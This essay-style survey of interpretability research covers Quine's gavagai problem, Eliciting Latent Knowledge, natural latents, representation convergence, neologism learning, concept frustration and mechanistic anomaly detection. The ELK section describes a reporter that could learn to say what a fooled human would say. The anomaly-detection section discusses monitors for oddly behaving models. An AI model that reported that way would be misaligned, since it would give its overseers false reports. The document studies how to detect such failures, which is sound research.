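In 1960, Quine described a similar problem with human languages. A linguist learning an unknown language notices that its speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because the two are always present together. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it.

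The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local word for "same". If that word means "part of the same animal as", the speakers' answers still fit the translation "rabbit part". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

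Changing the translation of "same" makes up for an odd choice elsewhere in the linguist's translation, as multiplication did in network B. Researchers have more evidence about a network than the linguist has about the speakers, because they can change its activations. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this extra evidence is not enough if nothing limits the translation.

The linguist could mistake rabbits for rabbit parts without consequence, because the two translations always lead to the same expectations. But two explanations of a network can agree on every test so far and still predict different behaviour in a new situation, where at least one of the predictions will be wrong.

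### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem of this sort, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose that, under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks normal, but the predictor may still represent the theft, because it had to model what would happen in the vault to predict the video. The problem is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and truthfully answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

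People can give the reporter correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter trained on those answers might learn either to translate what the predictor represents or to predict what a person watching the video would say.

| Situation | Translator's answer | Human predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | no | no |
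| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | no | yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first two situations, so training on those can't distinguish them. Adding the third situation makes things worse if the people supplying the answers are fooled, because training then penalises the translator for being right.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's activations would be simpler than predicting a person's answer. But translation might take more computation if the predictor represents the world very differently from how people do.

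Another difficulty is that the same explanation may fit a network in many ways. In logic, an interpretation matches each word with an object or a relation, and this settles which sentences are true. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has at least one interpretation that makes them all true. There are usually many, because swapping the objects and adjusting the relations to match produces another. A large network contains an enormous number of patterns that could serve as the objects.

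Suppose a reporter matches "the diamond" with the predictor's representation of the diamond's image, "the vault" with its representation of the video frame, and "in" with "appears within". Under this interpretation, "the diamond is in the vault" is true in the first situation and false in the second, as it should be, but it is also true in the third. This reporter contains no model of a person and accurately reports part of what the predictor represents, but it attaches the words to the wrong things. The training answers are consistent with this mistake.

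Researchers could catch the mistake by changing the predictor's representation of the image, leaving its representation of the diamond alone, and seeing whether the reporter's answer changed, but they would already have to know which representation was which. If Wentworth is right that most human concepts have a short translation into an AI system's terms, a preference for simple reporters has a reasonable chance of selecting the right one. If the predictor has no compact representation of a diamond, a reporter that relies on the image could be simpler than the correct one and fit every answer people can check.

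## Concepts and tests that do not begin with a human label

To train a reporter to say whether the diamond is in the vault, a person has to choose the question and supply the answers. Belief-state predictions need less human input but require a known data-generating process, and compact proofs require a right answer for every input. Researchers rarely have either for a large language model. Several other proposals try to work without them.

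### The case for looking

Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They begin their case for searching for these representations by asking why researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and truth when a network could organise information in an enormous number of ways. They compare this to the question, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody had seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe. They answer that researchers search with tools built to detect human concepts, such as probes trained on human labels.

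This is a good reason not to treat the published findings as a fair sample, but it doesn't show that anything is missing from them. If a method can't detect a certain kind of representation, we can't infer from its absence in the findings whether the system has it.

A second argument is that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description, even in mathematics or computer code. A property here is the set of all states that have it. Three units that are each either on or off have 2³ = 8 possible states, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. When the number of states is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no list could include every property. All finite descriptions can go on one list, shortest first, so they cannot cover every property.

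Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that this result concerns possible properties, and that a trained network may not represent any of the indescribable ones. In fact, no real network could represent one. Computers store weights and activations with a limited number of digits, so a real network has finitely many states, and its weights and code are a finite description of any distinction it computes. Such a description need not help anyone understand the distinction. For example, "Neuron 4,011 exceeds 2.3" is short and exact, but it isn't a concept. Counting therefore can't show whether networks use distinctions that people are unable to grasp.

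### What would count as a candidate

Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a candidate. The first two, which are also the conditions for identification, are that researchers can find the structure reproducibly and that changing it affects the model. The third is that attempts to interpret the structure keep giving weak or conflicting answers while the structure stays the same.

They also recommend controls. Almost any large change to an activation will disrupt a model, so researchers should compare the candidate with random directions of matched size and check that the model still writes fluently. Researchers should also vary the prompts and repeat the experiment in other contexts. They should justify the value they substitute for the original, because zero does not always mean that a representation is absent. Finally, they should look for candidates in one dataset and test them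 in another. A team that tried 1,000 directions on 100 outcomes would make 100,000 comparisons, and about 100 of those would look like one-in-a-thousand results by chance.

The interpretation condition is the weakest, because under it a failure to interpret a candidate counts as evidence. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate might later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

Their examples are all hypothetical. One is a representation that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to understand. Another, harder to understand, is active on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. They also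 imagine moving a model's activation from love towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The halfway point exists as a list of numbers, but it matters only if the model does something systematic there.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such representations may be more likely in agents that train together. They cite experiments in which cooperating agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at a task. This kind of training does less to preserve human categories, though a code that is hard to interpret may still express ordinary distinctions.

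### Davidson's objection

In 1974, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes no sense to speak of a conceptual scheme that nobody could translate into our own. He took having a conceptual scheme to mean having a language. Someone who claims that a creature's noises express concepts completely unlike ours therefore needs a reason to think that the noises are a language at all. They might reply that the creature's sentences fit the world, which means that most of them are true. But we explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that snow is white, and this translates the sentence. Davidson thought that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation, and so cannot make sense of a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable.

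Davidson also doubted that we could identify a partial failure of translation. To interpret others, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. We can then attribute any remaining difference either to their concepts or to their beliefs. Suppose a model has a feature that is active for both birds and bats. The model may have our concept of a bird and the false belief that bats are birds, or it may have a concept that covers flying animals.

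Researchers can argue that their evidence doesn't depend on translation, because they can locate a structure in a network, change it and measure what happens without treating it as a sentence that could be true. Interventions can also help them label a feature that responds to both birds and bats. If strengthening the feature makes the model predict feathers and eggs, "bird" is the better label, but if the model predicts only wings and flight, "flying animal" is better.

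This reply shows that there can be evidence for an untranslated structure, but not that the structure is a concept. Engineers can also locate a valve in an engine and show that it affects the engine's speed, but the valve has no meaning. A follower of Davidson could accept every experimental result and still refuse to call the structure a concept. This disagreement makes little difference to predicting or controlling the model.

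### Natural latents: when a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain its own. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

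mediation: P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the observations have in common. Once Alice knows the latent, she learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Redundancy means that she can work out the latent from either observation alone.

Suppose a machine rolls two dice and shows them only when both numbers are odd or both are even. Alice's latent is whether the numbers are odd or even. She can read it from either die. It also mediates between the dice: once she knows the numbers are even, seeing a 2 on the first die doesn't help her guess whether the second shows 2, 4 or 6. Bob's latent is the number on the first die. It mediates too, because once he knows that number, seeing the first die doesn't help him guess the second. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because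 the number on the first die determines whether both numbers are odd or even.

Alice could not recover her number from Bob's latent, "even". Her latent would also fail the redundancy condition, because the second die doesn't reveal the number on the first. Wentworth and Lorell's proof uses the same idea. Bob can always choose either observation as his latent, so Alice is guaranteed to recover her latent from his only if she can work it out from each observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

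Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately. In the paper's main example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly. Now consider whether heads or tails was more common in a batch. If the bias towards heads is 0.7, heads will almost certainly win both times. The batches are likely to disagree only when the bias is close to 0.5. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then limits the uncertainty of someone who knows only the bias:

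0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The 0 is the error in the mediation condition. If Bob thinks in terms of bias, he can therefore translate Alice's "mostly heads" with little error. "Mostly heads" is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. One coin that lands mostly heads might give 550 heads per batch and another 900, so even when we know a coin lands mostly heads, the first batch still helps to predict the second. The bias comes closer to meeting both conditions, because we can estimate it to within about 0.03 from either batch alone.

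The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the agents make the same predictions about the observations, divide the observations into the same parts, and have latents that explain everything the parts share. An AI system that predicts something people can't would break the first assumption for the observations where its concepts are most interesting. The theorem could still apply to observations about which the system and people make the same predictions.

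The translation may also be too complicated to find, and Bob may make further distinctions of his own. In the dice example, he can tell 2 from 4, while both are just "even" in Alice's latent. A human concept that is a natural latent therefore has a translation in the other agent's terms, but the agent may represent other things too. Wentworth and Lorell expect that many systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents, but they do not test this on neural networks.

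### Do independently trained systems agree?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One test uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that an image model represents most similarly, then the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If four of those captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

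Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the inputs, including how far apart they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these global measures can rise for reasons unrelated to agreement. When activations contain many numbers and researchers use few inputs, even unrelated representations get a positive score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

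To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set a threshold near the top of the shuffled scores:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

Calibration turns an observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.2. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on one global measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between ability and the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

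Later papers differ on how far this agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which link all the inputs using the smallest total length. The trees from more capable models had more links in common, which suggests agreement beyond small neighbourhoods. The agreement was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

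However, every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The trees therefore mostly repeat the evidence from neighbours. Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in language models kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question.

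Even the overlap of neighbours depends on the test. Shi and colleagues discuss a study in which it collapsed on larger sets of inputs, a result they attribute at least partly to scale. The ten photographs nearest to one of a beagle might show assorted dogs in a set of 1,000, but only beagles in the same pose in a set of a million. In the larger set, a model that processes captions is unlikely to have the same ten nearest neighbours.

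Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on the same distinction and people might still have no concept for it. Image classifiers come close to an example, since adversarial changes that people can't see often fool several networks in the same way. The overlap scores are also averages over photographs that people took and described, so they are weak evidence about unusual distinctions. Agreement is more useful for checking a particular candidate, because a distinction that appears in several independently trained systems is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

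### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues also proposed a way to create the new words they want for machine concepts. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers the model receives when it reads the word. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, a response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.

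Most of their first experiments taught human concepts to a model. In one, they asked a model to guess a number from 1 to 9, and it nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right number, while random guessing has a 69% chance after ten guesses. Teaching it a new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

In one experiment, a Gemma model rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. The model gave an average rating of 3.8 to answers produced when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. Their example of the second kind is a refusal to provide a recipe for tiramisu. The word captured part of the model's standard, but the difference in ratings is modest.

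In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked a model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, questions about each word, and had a second model turn the replies into one description. They then replaced the word with its description and checked whether the model behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples the word and the description each closed. A score above 100% means the answers went past the training examples.

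| Concept | New word | Description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which the model produced in an early experiment as a synonym for the word that led to single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. Both models treat it as a request for brevity, while a person would probably ask what it meant, although the concept is ordinary once explained.

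The researchers had chosen all seven concepts themselves, so these results don't show that the method can translate an unfamiliar one. A further experiment came closer by using a concept defined by a machine's predictions. It trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Requests with the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that gave five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn such a word, but the experiment didn't test whether people can.

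Plug-in evaluation is probably the most useful part of this work for studying unnamed representations, because a description can sound convincing and still fail when someone uses it, as the description for frequent use of "like" mostly did.

### Contradictions that point to a missing concept

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for missing concepts by finding places where known ones don't fit together. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But the Earth is round, so a diver who goes deeper gets closer to both poles at once, which the person can't explain without the missing concept of depth.

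In a network, the method compares the directions for known human concepts with directions from an SAE, which might represent unknown ones. Two known concepts, A and B, and an SAE direction, C, are "frustrated" if

sign of similarity(A, B) ≠ sign of [similarity(A, C) × similarity(B, C)]

Suppose the distances to the two poles have a similarity of −0.8 with each other, and depth has a similarity of −0.5 with the first distance and −0.6 with the second. The product of depth's two similarities is +0.3, which has the opposite sign to −0.8, so the three are frustrated with a strength of 0.3.

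The method measures similarity in a way that depends on the task:

similarity(q, d) = (q · Fd) ÷ √[(q · Fq) × (d · Fd)]

F is a matrix that gives more weight to parts of the activation that affect a classifier's prediction, averaged over inputs where the classifier is unsure. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0. If the prediction depends only on the first number, F gives the second no weight, and their similarity under F is 1.

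In simulations of the story about the poles, the frustration score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, but a score based on ordinary similarity did not distinguish the two. In 600 other artificial datasets, frustration made predictions less accurate for models that had to reason through the known concepts, but not for networks without that restriction.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines using positive sentiment, negative sentiment and emotional intensity. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both increase with emotional intensity. The second was telling gulls from terns using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one model with only the first two concepts and another with all three. Frustration between the first two concepts was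 lower in the models that had all three (p = 0.0488 for both tasks). This is weak evidence, because the p-value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten training runs that reused most of the same data.

The researchers already had the missing concepts and deliberately left them out, so the method has yet to discover a new one. A frustrated trio is logically consistent. For example, positive and negative headlines can both be more intense than neutral ones. The score shows that two concepts are related in a way their users might not expect, and it suggests which SAE direction to examine next. Because the score uses the strongest clash in the dictionary, a larger dictionary will tend to produce a higher score by chance.

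### Flagging unusual reasons

Sometimes it may be enough to know that a model has produced an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to predictors like the one that guards the diamond. A detector would use an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce normal-looking videos from its inputs, rather than the explanation that its developers trained it to match reality. On trusted plans, the predicted video shows the diamond because the predictor represents the diamond as being there. If a thief has put up a picture of the diamond, the video looks the same, but this explanation no longer accounts for it. The detector could raise an alarm without containing a label for "diamond" or "theft".

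The simplest detectors look for unusual activations without trying to explain them. Suppose two numbers in an activation are almost always nearly equal on trusted inputs, and their difference averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input that produces (1, −1) is then very unusual, even if 1 and −1 are both common values, because the difference of 2 is 20 standard deviations from the mean. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* notes that many detectors can identify what made an input unusual, such as a large value along one direction, and suggests that researchers could then try to interpret that direction.

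Anomaly detection has had mixed results so far. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors on models deliberately made to behave oddly, and some worked very well on some tasks. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the research group EleutherAI reports that its more mechanistic methods did not consistently outperform simple ones that used only activations. Detectors worked better when applied to whole batches of inputs together. They also detected adversarial images fairly easily, but the group did not test whether an attacker could evade the detectors.

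Anomaly detection can flag harmless inputs, because even an ordinary question in a rare language could produce unusual activations. It also misses anything that was present in the trusted data, so it won't flag a non-human concept that the model uses all the time. It can reveal when a model starts to work differently, but it can't list the concepts the model normally uses.

### A test plan for one unnamed direction

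A research team could combine parts of these proposals to study the SAE entry imagined earlier, which is active on a contract clause, a chess opening and one step of a recipe but has no agreed name. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first divides its texts into two groups. It uses the first to choose the entry and decide how to measure its effects, then writes down the remaining tests before looking at the second.

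**Recurrence.** The team trains another SAE from a different random start and looks for an entry that matches the original. From 10,000 new texts, it takes the 100 on which the original entry is most active, then does the same for each of the 20,000 entries in the new SAE. Two unrelated entries would share one text on average (100 × 100 ÷ 10,000), but the best of 20,000 unrelated entries would typically share about seven by chance. The team confirms this by shuffling the texts and repeating the search. The real match shares 61. The team also trains a larger SAE. If that replaced the original entry with separate ones for contracts, chess and recipes, and these had different effects on the model, the original was probably a blend and the team would stop investigating it.

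The team sets the entry to zero on new texts where it is active and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Zero is a reasonable replacement because the entry is inactive on most texts. The team also makes equally large changes along 99 random directions. Removing the entry increases the model's loss by 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the most harmful random direction. If the entry were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing the largest increase.

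**Attempted translation.** Strengthening the entry makes words such as "unless" and "otherwise" more likely. A lawyer on the team suggests that it represents a fallback for when the main plan fails. This fits a clause about late payment, a chess line for when the opponent declines a sacrifice, and an instruction to add flour if the dough is sticky. The team tests the description on 100 new pairs of passages. The passages in each pair share a topic, but the entry is active on only one of them. People who use the description to sort the 200 passages are right 64% of the time.

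| Test | Unnamed entry | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Texts shared with the best match in a new SAE | 61 of 100 | about 7 of 100 after shuffling |
| Increase in loss | 0.08 | 0.02 for the most harmful random direction |
| Passages sorted correctly | 64% | 50% by guessing |

The label "fallback" does better than guessing, but it misses most of what separates the two groups. The team asks linguists, chess players and cooks for other descriptions and tests them the same way. It also trains a new word on text that the model writes when the entry is strong, asks the model what the word means, and runs a plug-in evaluation on the answer. If one of these descriptions reaches 95%, the entry represents a distinction that people can understand but had no short name for.

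If every description fails, the team can try teaching with examples instead, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters. People study passages marked "active" or "inactive" and then sort new ones. If they sort 90% correctly, they have learned the distinction even though nobody can define it. But suppose they stay near 64% after hundreds of examples, while a language model from another developer reaches 93% after studying the same ones. This would show that the examples contain enough information to learn the distinction, making the entry a much stronger candidate for something people find hard to grasp.
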